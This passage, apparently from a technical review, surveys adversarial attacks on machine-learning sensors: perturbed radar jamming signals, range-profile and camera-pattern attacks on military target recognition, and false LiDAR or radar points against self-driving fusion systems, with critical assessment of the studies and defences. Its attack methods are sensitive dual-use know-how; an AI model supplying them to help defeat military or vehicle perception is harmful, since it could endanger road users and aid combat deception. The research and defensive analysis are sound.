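In the previous section, an attacker on the ground couldn't repaint individual pixels of a radar image. A jammer has more freedom because it generates the signal it transmits, including every sample of a false target. Xing and colleagues add a change δ to the jamming signal x and

maximise E[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)], with every value of δ between −0.05 and 0.05.

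Here f is a network the attacker has trained, y is the correct jamming type, and the loss L grows as the network's output moves away from y. The signal's values run from −1 to 1. T is a random distortion, and E averages over many of them. The method is again expectation over transformation, with radio distortions instead of the camera angles used for the toy turtle.

The program cuts the signal into three pieces at random points, shifts each piece slightly in time, and then either rotates its phase or adds noise. These distortions represent a clock mismatch, an unknown phase and background noise, respectively.

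The cuts are meant to stop the change from relying on one network's response to the complete pattern. They don't correspond to anything physical, since a clock error would shift the whole signal at once, but they account for most of the improvement. Without cuts, the attack fooled other networks 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a standard attack with no distortions. With the signal cut into three pieces, the rate was 67 per cent.

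Xing and colleagues say that limiting the change to 0.05 keeps it hidden in clutter and in the rounding errors of the radar's digital converter. The claim about rounding errors is doubtful, because an 8-bit converter covering the range from −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.008, so the largest permitted change spans about six steps.

### Nine networks and 72 transfer paths

Real recordings of military jamming are classified, so the researchers simulated 1,000 signals for each of ten kinds of jamming, six single types and four combinations. The radar pulse was a 20-microsecond chirp with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. They attacked 100 signals of each kind. All nine networks recognised more than 98 per cent of the unaltered signals.

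The test used each of the nine networks in turn as the attacker's own and sent the altered signals to the other eight, giving 72 transfer paths. The average success rate was 67.01 per cent, compared with 56.65 per cent for VMI-FGSM, the best earlier method. The new method's rate ranged from 50 to 80 per cent depending on which network the attacker used, and VMI-FGSM did slightly better for two of the nine.

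The networks belong to three families. Convolutional networks detect patterns in short stretches of the signal, recurrent networks process it in order and retain information about earlier parts, and transformers compare distant parts directly.

| Change computed on | Tested on | VMI-FGSM | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63% | 77% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 34% | 53% |
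| Recurrent | Convolutional | 59% | 60% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 37% | 43% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 51% | 67% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 60% | 71% |

Transformers were the hardest to fool with signals altered using a network from another family. Success rates for individual pairs of networks varied widely around the averages, and the lowest was only a little over 20 per cent.

Xing and colleagues call the attack black-box, but they assume the attacker knows the form of the target network's input. They also describe only one simulated dataset for all nine networks, so the attacker's network was presumably trained on the same kind of signals as its target. The attack would probably succeed less often against a foreign radar's network, which would have been trained on other data and might take a different length of signal, or a plot of frequency against time.

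Any wrong label counted as a successful attack, even though an attacker gains nothing if the network confuses two kinds of repeater jamming that call for the same response. The study didn't test how a radar would respond to the labels. All ten labels are kinds of jamming, so the experiment also couldn't test whether a network would accept a false target as real.

### Does the false target survive the matched filter?

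An alteration that fools the network would be useless if it also destroyed the false target. Xing and colleagues therefore compare the matched filter's output for the original and altered signals, using two measures:

peak attenuation = 10 log₁₀(highest peak before / highest peak after)
rise of the noise floor = 10 log₁₀(background after / background before)

Peak attenuation and the rise in the noise floor are both measured in terms of power. The noise floor is the level of the background, which is everything outside the main peak and its immediate surroundings. In an example with several dense false targets, the peak attenuation was 0.000 decibels, so the highest peak lost no power. The noise floor rose by 5.812 decibels, which made the background 3.8 times as strong.

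It isn't surprising that the peak survived, because the matched filter responds more strongly to a copy of the pulse than to a small, noise-like change. Older attacks with the same limit on δ would probably preserve the peak too, but Xing and colleagues give no figures for them. An attenuation of exactly zero is harder to explain, since a random change of this size should move the peak by about a hundredth of a decibel. The software may have scaled each output to its own highest peak before the comparison, which would always give zero.

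The higher noise floor raises the CFAR detector's threshold. Xing and colleagues state that the rise is within the detector's tolerance, but they report no test with a detector. In the earlier example, the threshold was 22 times the average background. If the background becomes 3.8 times as strong, the threshold rises to about 84 times the original background. A false target 1,000 times stronger than the original background would still pass, but one 50 times stronger would pass only before the alteration. The simulated signals contained three to six false targets each, and a measure that covers only the highest peak doesn't show whether the weaker ones would still be detected.

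The rise could also be smaller in practice, because a real receiver adds its own thermal noise to the background. If that noise were as strong as the original background, the total would rise by 3.8 decibels instead of 5.8.

In a separate simulation, Xing and colleagues tested whether the alterations still fooled the network after distortion. They shifted 256 altered signals by up to 30 samples in either direction and rotated their phase by every possible angle. The network still mislabelled all of them, while the older attacks' success rate fell to about 72 per cent under some distortions. But the researchers had selected signals on which the attack already worked, and they appear to have tested them on ResNet18, the network used to compute the alterations. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack would fool an unknown network.

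### Misleading a network that names aircraft

Other researchers have attacked the networks that identify the target itself. Many of these networks use a high-resolution range profile, which shows how strongly each slice of an object reflects along the radar's line of sight. With a bandwidth of 500 MHz, each slice is 30 centimetres deep, so an aircraft 24 metres long fills about 80 range cells seen from the front. A profile contains less information than a SAR image, but the radar doesn't need a long flight to collect it. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) notes that the small size of a profile makes real-time processing possible.

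*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) is designed to recognise jamming and target at the same time, because the matched filter's output puts the jammer's peaks in the same range profile as the target's. Most existing recognition networks are designed for input with little or no jamming.

The first attacks changed every range cell. In a 2019 example that Gao and colleagues reproduce in their review, a pattern of small changes caused a network to label an An-26 transport aircraft as a Yak-42 airliner. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition*, computed changes for individual profiles and universal changes meant to work on many profiles. These attacks altered only the data, and a jammer would struggle to reproduce them. To lower the value in a cell, for instance, it would have to cancel part of the aircraft's echo with a signal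 of exactly the right phase.

According to Gao and colleagues, a 2022 method by Du, Cong and colleagues searches for the range cells where an added pulse misleads the network most. The search uses differential evolution, which is similar to the genetic algorithm that placed the reflectors in the previous section. A jammer would then add pulses of chosen strengths only in those cells. In one example, the network labelled an An-26 as a Cessna.

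This is much closer to what a repeater could produce. But cells 30 centimetres deep require a timing accuracy of about 2 nanoseconds. And a repeater in the tail that only delays the signal couldn't alter the part of the profile that comes from the nose.

The aircraft's range profile changes as it turns. A turn of 1.7 degrees moves a reflecting point on the wing, 10 metres from the centreline, by a whole cell along the line of sight. The cells that mislead the network from one direction may therefore be the wrong ones a moment later. Gao and colleagues criticise the 2022 method for leaving out this effect and list it among the open problems for attacks on range profiles.

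### What the simulation leaves out

Timing is the most obvious obstacle for the 2026 attack. Computing each altered signal took 0.80 seconds on average, 40,000 times the length of the radar pulse. Using one random distortion per step, instead of averaging over ten, cut the time only to 0.55 seconds and lowered the average success rate on other networks from 67 to 60 per cent. A standard one-step attack would be much faster, but its success rate was 40 per cent. Xing and colleagues accept that their method is too slow for real-time use and propose training a second network to produce the change in a single step.

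A jammer could compute signals in advance for a radar that always sends the same pulse. An adaptive radar makes this harder by changing its chirp, because each new chirp gives the jammer a different signal to alter. The study used only one pulse design, so it doesn't show whether an alteration computed for one chirp would work on another.

The receiver may remove part of the alteration before it reaches the network. The radar's chirp occupies only 10 MHz, but some of the simulated jamming had a bandwidth of up to 40 MHz, so the sampled signal must cover at least that much. If the alteration's power is spread evenly over 40 MHz, a receiver that admits only the chirp's band removes three quarters of it. The distortions in the optimisation don't include such a filter.

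Travel through the air would change the signal further, because reflections from the ground would add delayed copies and fast movement would spread it in frequency. Xing and colleagues say their model lacks both effects. A real radar would also receive echoes from aircraft and the ground, which would change the network's input. Xing and colleagues plan tests with radio hardware, first to check whether the alteration survives transmission over the air.

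Even then, the attacker wouldn't know whether the attack had worked. Gao and colleagues point out that an opponent's radar gives the attacker no feedback on how the network labelled the jamming. The attacker might see the radar change frequency, but couldn't easily tell which label caused the change.

### Defences tested on these networks

In 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no published defence for range-profile networks. They suggested borrowing defences from speech recognition, where programs compress or slightly distort a recording before recognising it, to disrupt an attacker's changes.

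Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, combined three defences: adversarial training, a network that removes noise from the profile before classification, and a check of the result for anomalies. On 6,000 measured profiles of three types of air target, the combination reduced the attack success rate to 9.2 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered profiles by 2.1 percentage points and slowed recognition by less than 20 per cent. The profiles were real, but the attacks changed numbers in a data file, so the study did not test the defences against a jammer that adds pulses to a few cells.

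The closest test of networks that recognise jamming concerns radio communication between aircraft and control towers. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Learning for Air Transportation Communication Jamming*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on seven kinds of simulated jamming, then retrained it on attacked signals. They copied its early layers, which extract features from the signal, into a second network for a different radio environment and trained only the final layers there. This gave the second network some protection without being trained on attacked signals itself, and Liu and colleagues report good results in simulation. The method could suit radars, which also have to work in changing surroundings, but the signals and the types of jamming would be different.

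Xing and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unknown how much of their 67 per cent would remain after adversarial training. Changes computed on convolutional networks fooled transformers only about half of the time, so a simple check would be for a radar to run one network of each type and treat disagreement as a warning. An attacker who expected this could compute the change on both types at once, but the change would then have to fool both networks within the same limit.

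## Painted, printed and heated patterns against military cameras

Armed forces use neural networks to search drone and satellite pictures for vehicles and aircraft, and a pattern on a target can make the network miss it. When researchers computed patterns for a known network and added them to recorded images, the network failed to detect almost every vehicle. In an outdoor test by RAND, an American research organisation, printed patterns on a Jeep disturbed the networks only while the camera drone flew below about 30 metres.

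A camera sends out no signal, so an attacker has no return to forge and changes the object's appearance instead. The camera records that appearance accurately. The error is in the learned model, as with the reflectors on a tank.

### Hiding, renaming and inventing objects

For each of many possible boxes in an image, a detector such as YOLOv3 estimates the probability that the box contains an object, called the objectness score, and the probability of each label. A pattern that lowers the objectness score can hide a tank from the detector. One that shifts the label probabilities can make the detector label the tank as a lorry, and one that raises the objectness score on bare ground can cause a false detection.

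The same calculation can serve all these purposes. The attacker writes down a list O of the objects that the detector should report, then follows the gradient as in the first section, changing the image x′ in steps of size α:

x′ → x′ − α · sign(∂L(x′, O)/∂x′),

with the same kind of limit on how far each pixel may change. L is the loss that engineers use to train the detector, and it measures how far the detector's output is from the list. Training adjusts the network until its output fits the picture, whereas the attack adjusts the picture until the output fits the false list. An empty list makes every object vanish, and a list with an invented tank makes the detector report one.

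An attacker using a printed pattern can change only the object's surface, but can change it as strongly as the ink allows. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the calculation used to design it averages over them, as it did for the toy turtle.

A decoy works by looking like the real thing, whereas a computed pattern exploits a particular network's errors and need not resemble anything. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) shows outlines of Tu-95 bombers that Russia painted on the tarmac of its Engels-2 air base. A person might mistake such an outline for a bomber in a satellite picture, as might any network that has learned what bombers look like. The painter therefore doesn't need to know which network the opponent uses. Even the perfect network imagined in the first section, which would ignore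 a computed pattern, might accept the outline in a picture taken from directly above.

### What a heated pattern would require

A colour print may be invisible to a thermal camera, which records the heat that surfaces radiate. Two inks at the same temperature look the same if they radiate equally well. To create a thermal pattern, an attacker has to warm or cool parts of the surface, or cover them with a material that radiates less. Bare metal, for example, mostly reflects its surroundings and can look very cold under a clear sky.

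For a small temperature difference ΔT, the radiation L at wavelength λ changes by about

ΔL/L = 14,388 · ΔT/(λT²),

with λ in micrometres and the temperature T in kelvins. Mid-wave infrared cameras work at roughly 3 to 5 micrometres. At 4 micrometres and 27 °C, a surface one degree warmer gives off 4 per cent more radiation, which a good camera registers easily.

Holding the pattern steady is harder because wind cools the warm patches, heat spreads sideways through metal and blurs their edges, and sunlight or a running engine adds its own pattern. A surface 10 degrees warmer than the air loses very roughly 150 watts per square metre in a light wind, so a large pattern needs a substantial power supply.

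### A digital overlay that made vehicles vanish

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a purely digital attack on detectors of military vehicles in visible light and mid-wave infrared. The researchers computed a faint pattern and laid it over the whole video frame, so a real attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream.

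The recordings show nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each drove in a circle 100 metres across, so the camera captured it from all sides, at distances from 1 to 4.5 kilometres. The results combine all viewing angles. The team trained a YOLOv3 detector for each type of recording and had full access to the detector when computing the pattern.

Each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which was hard to see. In a first test on daytime infrared video, the detector found 70 per cent of the vehicles without the overlay and 4 per cent with it. The effect did not grow steadily as the limit was raised. The detector found 14 per cent of the vehicles at a limit of 5 levels but 37 per cent at 6, so one computed pattern can evidently hide vehicles much better than another.

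The team then computed a pattern using only vehicles at 1,500 metres and tested it at the other distances. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, identifies them correctly and raises fewer false alarms.

| Distance | Score without overlay | Score with overlay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
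| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The abstract reports a median reduction of more than 95 per cent across distances, but the median of these seven results is 90 per cent. The 100 per cent reduction at 4,500 metres means little because the detector hardly worked at that distance even without the pattern. Random noise of the same strength lowered the average score by less than 1 per cent, so the computed pattern itself caused the failure.

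The overlay works at every distance partly because it is fixed to the camera's frame, so its size in the image stays the same. A pattern painted on a vehicle would shrink in the image with distance, because the vehicle covers fewer pixels at 4 kilometres than at 1 kilometre.

Van Lier and colleagues also computed patterns from two vehicle types and tested them on the other types. They then applied each pattern to the other kinds of recording. The table shows the average reduction in the detector's score.

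| Pattern computed on | Visible light, day | Infrared, day | Infrared, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light, day | 75% | 7% | 2% |
| Infrared, day | 29% | 97% | 39% |
| Infrared, night | 18% | 42% | 87% |

The patterns transferred poorly even though the three detectors had the same design. Each detector was trained on different pictures and made different errors. Ink being invisible in infrared played no part, because the team added every pattern by computer. An attacker who expects a daylight camera and meets an infrared one would therefore achieve very little with this method.

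The overlay would also be difficult to reproduce with heat. If the darkest and brightest parts of an infrared image are 30 degrees apart, 8 of 255 levels correspond to less than one degree. The attacker would have to control temperatures that finely across the entire scene, including the ground and the sky.

### Printed patterns on a moving Jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) studied whether an opponent could hide objects from American military AI. They printed patterns, fixed them to a Jeep Wrangler and drove it through high desert with buildings and dense foliage. A drone filmed it from ground level up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They also laid patterns on the ground along the route.

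The test favoured the attacker because Zhang and colleagues had full knowledge of the three detectors. They had trained one on satellite images of many kinds of object, one on overhead images of cars and one on drone pictures of a Humvee. When they added the patterns to images digitally, the detection scores fell almost to zero.

Without the patterns, all three detectors drew a box around the Jeep in most frames, although none had a label for a Jeep and the satellite detector often called it a building. With the patterns attached, two of the detectors split the Jeep into two objects in example images taken from 100 feet (about 30 metres). Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. The study gives no outdoor success rates or separate results by angle.

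Two detection boxes on one Jeep might confuse a program that counts vehicles or measures their size, but they are a poor disguise because an analyst would still receive an alert at the right place.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft might take a pattern at least as large as a football field. With the same lens, a pattern would have to be 250 times as wide at 25,000 feet as at 100 feet to cover as many pixels. But a surveillance camera would zoom in, which would show both the vehicle and the pattern in more detail. The 30-metre limit therefore applies only to the camera and patterns tested.

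The defender still has the advantage of choosing the zoom. Zhang and colleagues point out that the defender can also analyse an image at several sizes, and that a pattern is unlikely to work at all of them. A detector that recognises vehicles from very few pixels would be especially useful, because fine patterns blur away before the vehicle does.

The viewing angle can be just as damaging to a pattern. In one of RAND's examples, the aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, about 250 kilometres away. From there, a flat pattern on a roof would appear squashed to 3 per cent of its length or less.

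Video also gives the detector many chances to identify a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern worked in 99 per cent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That is frequent enough for a tracker, but the calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle might stay hidden for much longer, until it turned or the drone changed position.

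Both experiments used old detector designs. RAND used Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, and the other experiment used YOLOv3, from 2018. Van Lier and colleagues say it is unknown how well their overlay would work on the best current detectors or on those that combine several frames. The ATLAS tests of LiDAR detectors showed that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more resistance to attack.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

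In August 2023, a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Russia later put tyres on aircraft at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, where DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 on each wing. According to The War Zone, the tyres are probably there to confuse missiles that compare an infrared image with stored pictures of their targets. Ukraine was already using such missiles, including the Storm Shadow.

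Image matching can work without a neural network. In a simple version, the missile slides the stored picture across the camera's view, much as a matched filter does with a radar pulse. Suppose the picture has 50 bright cells for the aircraft and 50 dark ones for the ground, and each cell adds 1 to the score if it matches the view and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. A bare bomber scores 100. If tyres darken 5 of the bright cells, the score falls to 90, and if they darken 20, to 60.

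Twenty tyres a metre across would cover only about a tenth of a Tu-95's wing, so judged by area they would interfere little with recognition. A program that compares edges could have more trouble, because the tyres' combined circumference is about 63 metres, roughly the length of the wing's outline. The tyres' edges matter only if the missile's camera can resolve objects a metre across.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). She called this a classic unclassified example. The moderator had just spoken of Russian tactics in Ukraine, and Moore probably had the bombers in mind, but she mentioned no country, weapon or test in that passage. The transcript therefore supports a weaker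 claim than The War Zone's headline, which says that the US military confirmed the site's explanation.

Her remark is expert testimony that tyres can confuse some vision models, but it doesn't establish why Russia put them there or whether any missile missed because of them. The War Zone had described the tactic's effectiveness as unknown in an earlier report. The Russian channel that posted a picture of a tyre-covered Su-34 gave no reason for the tyres, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*. Some observers thought they might give physical protection against drones. Russia was still using them a year later, which suggests that somebody considers them worthwhile, though tyres are cheap enough to use without knowing whether they work.

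There is also no sign that anyone computed where to put the tyres. They are closer to ordinary camouflage than to an adversarial example, and may work because the stored pictures or training images contain no aircraft with tyres on top.

Moore used the example to argue for faster retraining. If it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, she said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. Central Command planned an exercise for October 2024 to find out whether soldiers could adapt vision models themselves. Five groups of users would try out models from five companies without help from the companies' engineers.

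### How serious is the military threat?

Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic papers imply. They say that attackers need to know too much about the target system and that ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also states that much academic work on such attacks is far removed from operations and may fail in the real world.

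Six months before RAND's study, Alhajjar's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, called these attacks a "tangible threat." Alhajjar, then at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that military AI will operate where the enemy has the time and motive to prepare attacks and controls much of the environment. That is a good reason to expect attempts, but his evidence that they would succeed comes from civilian examples, such as tape that makes a self-driving car change lanes. He cites no military field test.

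In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment claims that adversarial examples could disrupt an entire military operation. Chen simulated an air attack on an airfield in a commercial wargame. Without adversarial patterns on the airfield, the attackers located it in a second and destroyed it in six minutes, losing no aircraft. With the patterns, they took almost 12 minutes to locate it, lost four aircraft and gave up after about 31 minutes.

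But Chen assumed that the patterns worked. The simulation represented them by lowering the target's detectability from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. It therefore shows how much an attacker could lose through poor recognition, and a camouflage net with the same assumed effect would have produced the same result.

RAND's evidence also has gaps. Its researchers tested how much an attacker needs to know by attacking a classifier of small everyday images. The attack cut accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent with full knowledge of the classifier, and to 18 per cent without knowing its design or training data. This hardly supports the claim that attackers need a great deal of knowledge. However, the images all came from one uniform collection, so the attacker's substitute model may have been unusually similar to the target. TNO's poor results across cameras suggest that not knowing the sensor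 would weaken an attack much more.

RAND's study makes its direct comparison of adversarial attacks with ordinary methods on sound recordings. A program that identifies speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on unaltered recordings and 70 per cent after an adversarial attack. Its accuracy was 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a reduced sampling rate. The adversarial attack was at a disadvantage, however, because it was designed for speech transcription. For cameras, the argument for nets, smoke and dummies is based on experience and cost.

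The study also covers only hiding, and leaves decoys and other false detections to later work. Van Lier and colleagues tested only hiding too, so neither experiment shows how often a printed pattern could make a military camera report a vehicle on empty ground.

TNO's strong results are consistent with RAND's conclusion about physical patterns, because TNO's overlay requires access to the camera or its video. RAND's researchers set such attacks aside, reasoning that an intruder in the network could do worse things. An intruder might still prefer the overlay, because a normal-looking picture attracts less attention than a dead camera. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful overlay attack unlikely but potentially severe. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, names strong cyber defence as the first protection against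 many, probably most, adversarial attacks.

Physical patterns seem most useful on stationary targets such as buildings and parked aircraft, which have room for a large pattern and which satellites pass over at predictable times. Patterns might also work against small attack drones, which fly close to their targets. But a drone approaching at 100 kilometres an hour covers RAND's 30 metres in about a second. A pattern that first works at that distance would be too late to stop a drone already on course, unless the drone relied on the detector to keep finding the target until impact.

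## Does a second sensor expose the false object? Camera and radar together

A camera with a clear view of an empty road can expose a false car on radar, but only if the software that combines the two sensors' data gives the camera enough weight. In an October 2026 test of five camera-radar systems, false radar points did little harm, while blurred camera images did a great deal. These systems rely mainly on the camera, which limits the damage from a forged return but also how much the radar can help when the camera fails.

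Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, and researchers who have fooled one sensor often recommend it as the remedy. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed in April 2026, 16 propose a defence based on fusion. The reviewers found that such proposals often lack evidence that the fusion software would catch the attack in question.

### Where the data meet

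*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes three kinds of fusion. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data, for instance by adding the radar points to the camera image as an extra layer, and one network processes the result. In mid-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into features (numerical descriptions of shapes, edges and positions), which the software then merges. Late fusion keeps the sensors' data separate until near the end and may combine two finished lists of objects.

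With finished lists, a programmer can write rules for what happens when the lists conflict. Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, the two open-source driving systems from the LiDAR experiments, use such rules. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that written rules are easier to debug than a neural network. In early and mid-level fusion, the network learns from its training data how to handle a conflict. If those data contain rain and dirty lenses but no forgeries, nobody knows how the network will respond to a forgery until it is tested.

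Some systems also process the sensor data in sequence. They first find cars in the camera image and draw a box around each, then look for LiDAR points only in the directions those boxes cover. A false LiDAR car on an empty road has no camera box, so the system ignores it, but it also ignores any real car that the camera missed.

### Radar 0.9, camera 0.1

Suppose the radar reports a car ahead with a confidence of 0.9, the camera's network gives 0.1 for the same place, and the software reports a car if the combined result is above 0.5. An "either sensor" rule reports the car because the radar alone is confident enough. A "both sensors" rule rejects it. A weighted average gives

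0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w,

where w is the radar's weight. The result is 0.58 for a weight of 0.6 and 0.42 for a weight of 0.4, so in this conflict the average simply follows the sensor with the larger weight.

To compare the rules, suppose that each sensor gives 0.9 when it detects a car and 0.1 when it doesn't. In clear weather each misses 10 per cent of real cars, independently of the other, and in fog the camera misses 60 per cent. An attacker forges 100 cars on the radar in clear weather, and the camera's network mistakenly confirms five of them.

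| Rule | Real cars missed out of 1,000, clear | Real cars missed out of 1,000, fog | Forged cars reported out of 100, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Both sensors | 190 | 640 | 5 |
| Average, radar weight 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average, radar weight 0.4 | 100 | 600 | 5 |

The "both sensors" rule removes 95 of the 100 ghosts, but in clear weather it misses 19 times as many real cars as the "either sensor" rule. In fog it misses almost two thirds of the real cars. A car may be hit from behind if it brakes for a ghost, or drive into a real obstacle it misses, so a designer has to consider both errors when choosing a rule.

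One problem is that a rule with fixed weights treats every camera score of 0.1 alike. If the camera has a clear view of bare tarmac, the low score is good evidence that no car is there. But if fog or a lorry blocks the view, the score isn't evidence either way, and the software should rely on the radar.

### The October 2026 test of camera and radar

Zhou and colleagues tested two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, and three systems that estimate the distance to each point in the camera image, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN. All five ran on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives with camera, radar and LiDAR data. The researchers altered the data from one sensor at a time and left the other intact.

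They distorted the front camera's images in eight ways. Three were ordinary blurs, like those from a dirty lens. Four imitated motion blur, which an attacker can cause by directing sound at a camera's image stabiliser. One imitated an extra lens held in front of the camera. In the radar data, they falsified the distances of points, added false points or deleted real ones.

The table shows the results for vertical motion blur and two of the radar attacks. For the detectors, it gives the change in mean average precision, the score used for the military camera detectors in the previous section. For the other three systems, it gives the change in average distance error.

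| System | Weakest blur | Strongest blur | 50% extra radar points | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (score) | −20% | −25% | −2% | −4% |
| CRN (score) | −14% | −25% | −7% | −8% |
| RC-PDA (error) | +48% | +175% | +2% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | +251% | +412% | +2% | +13% |
| DORN (error) | +104% | +333% | +1% | +17% |

These percentages compare each result with the unattacked result from the same experiment, because the unattacked scores differ between experiments. CRN, for example, scored 0.473 in the camera experiments and 0.575 in the radar experiments. The paper's text reports that the weakest blur raised the distance error by 251 per cent, but this is true only for Cam&mmWave. RC-PDA has two sets of camera results, and the table uses the first. In the second, its error rose by 37 and 116 per cent.

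The table alone doesn't prove that cameras are the weaker sensor, because heavy blur and a few extra points are not equally severe attacks. Deleting 70 per cent of the radar points lowered the detectors' scores by only about 3 per cent, which is a better sign of how little they use the radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The detectors also give unreliable points less weight. They therefore usually discard a false point on an empty road.

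The 25 per cent loss may understate the blur's effect. Under all eight distortions, RADIANT's score never fell below 0.27 and CRN's never fell below 0.35, however strong the distortion. The nuScenes cars carry six cameras, and the researchers altered only the front one. The scores probably stopped falling because the other five still worked. If so, the detectors may have missed nearly everything ahead of the car. The front radar was intact throughout but didn't make up for the loss.

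The study measured general degradation and did not try to create a chosen object. It defined an attack's strength as the number of false points, as a percentage of the real ones. It did not arrange the points, as MadRadar does, to imitate a car that moves consistently from frame to frame. With 10 per cent extra points, both detectors scored slightly better than without an attack, so differences of 1 or 2 per cent mean little. The results make it plausible that a camera would suppress a phantom car on an empty road, but they don't show how often.

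### False points in line with a real car

An attacker can avoid disagreement between the camera and radar by placing the false object in the same direction as a real one that the camera already detects. A single camera measures direction well but can't measure distance directly, so the box around a detected car covers a long, widening pyramid of space, called a frustum, and anything inside it is consistent with the box.

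Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, used this geometry to attack systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. They first placed false LiDAR points without regard to the camera. Three of the four fusion networks generally accepted fewer than 5 per cent of these false objects. The fourth, EPNET, accepted more, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack. The usual reply to spoofing, that a second sensor will expose the false object, therefore holds for simple attacks on most of these networks.

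The researchers then placed the points in front of or behind real cars, inside the frustum. In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points, and they added a random cluster of 20 points 7 metres behind it. The fusion network detected a car at the false position and missed the real one, because it allows only one object per camera box. A random cluster worked about as well as a carefully copied car shape.

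Using recorded street scenes from KITTI, they simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven networks, four of which combined both sensors. Nearly all cars between 15 and 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one of many combinations of point count and position worked. The attacks used 2 to 200 false points, placed anywhere from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. The share of attackable cars is not the success rate of a single attempt, and an attacker on the road wouldn't know in advance which combination would work.

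The attack also passed the checks for empty space described in the LiDAR section. CARLO looks for laser beams that pass through a supposed car, but a real car in front of the ghost blocks them. More than 92 per cent of the successful attacks still worked with CARLO switched on. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher, which looks for missing shadows, it did much worse than its designers had reported and rejected most of the real cars too. They say the original test used the true positions of objects, which a car on the road doesn't have, instead of a detector's output.

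Like the "both sensors" rule, CARLO's filter against ghosts can remove real objects, which gives attackers a new way to hide a car. By placing false points behind a real car, an attacker can make beams appear to pass through it, so CARLO rejects the car as a ghost. With up to 200 false points, this worked in more than 40 per cent of cases at 50 metres.

Hallyburton and colleagues moved the false points gradually because a tracker might catch a car that suddenly jumps 7 metres. They used a tracker that rejects measurements too far from its prediction. In a junction scene, they inserted ten clusters over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight and then predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five clusters over one second made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which could lead cruise control to speed up.

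They also tested Apollo, which detects objects separately in camera and LiDAR data before combining the results. They altered recorded data from a driving simulator, ran Apollo on it and replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator, where the car braked hard for an object that wasn't there. In a more limited physical test, they used a laser behind a parked car to move clusters of false points nearer and farther in the data from a real VLP-16 LiDAR, but both the laser and the LiDAR stayed still. In 2021 nobody had fully shown how to aim the laser at a moving car. Sato's team later did, but not in an attack on fusion.

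Apparent size offers a partial check. A car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres fills the same angle as an object 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres, which could be a van. At 55 metres, the object would have to be 4 metres wide, wider than any ordinary road vehicle. A network that compared the width of the camera box with the LiDAR distance could reject the larger displacements but not the smaller ones.

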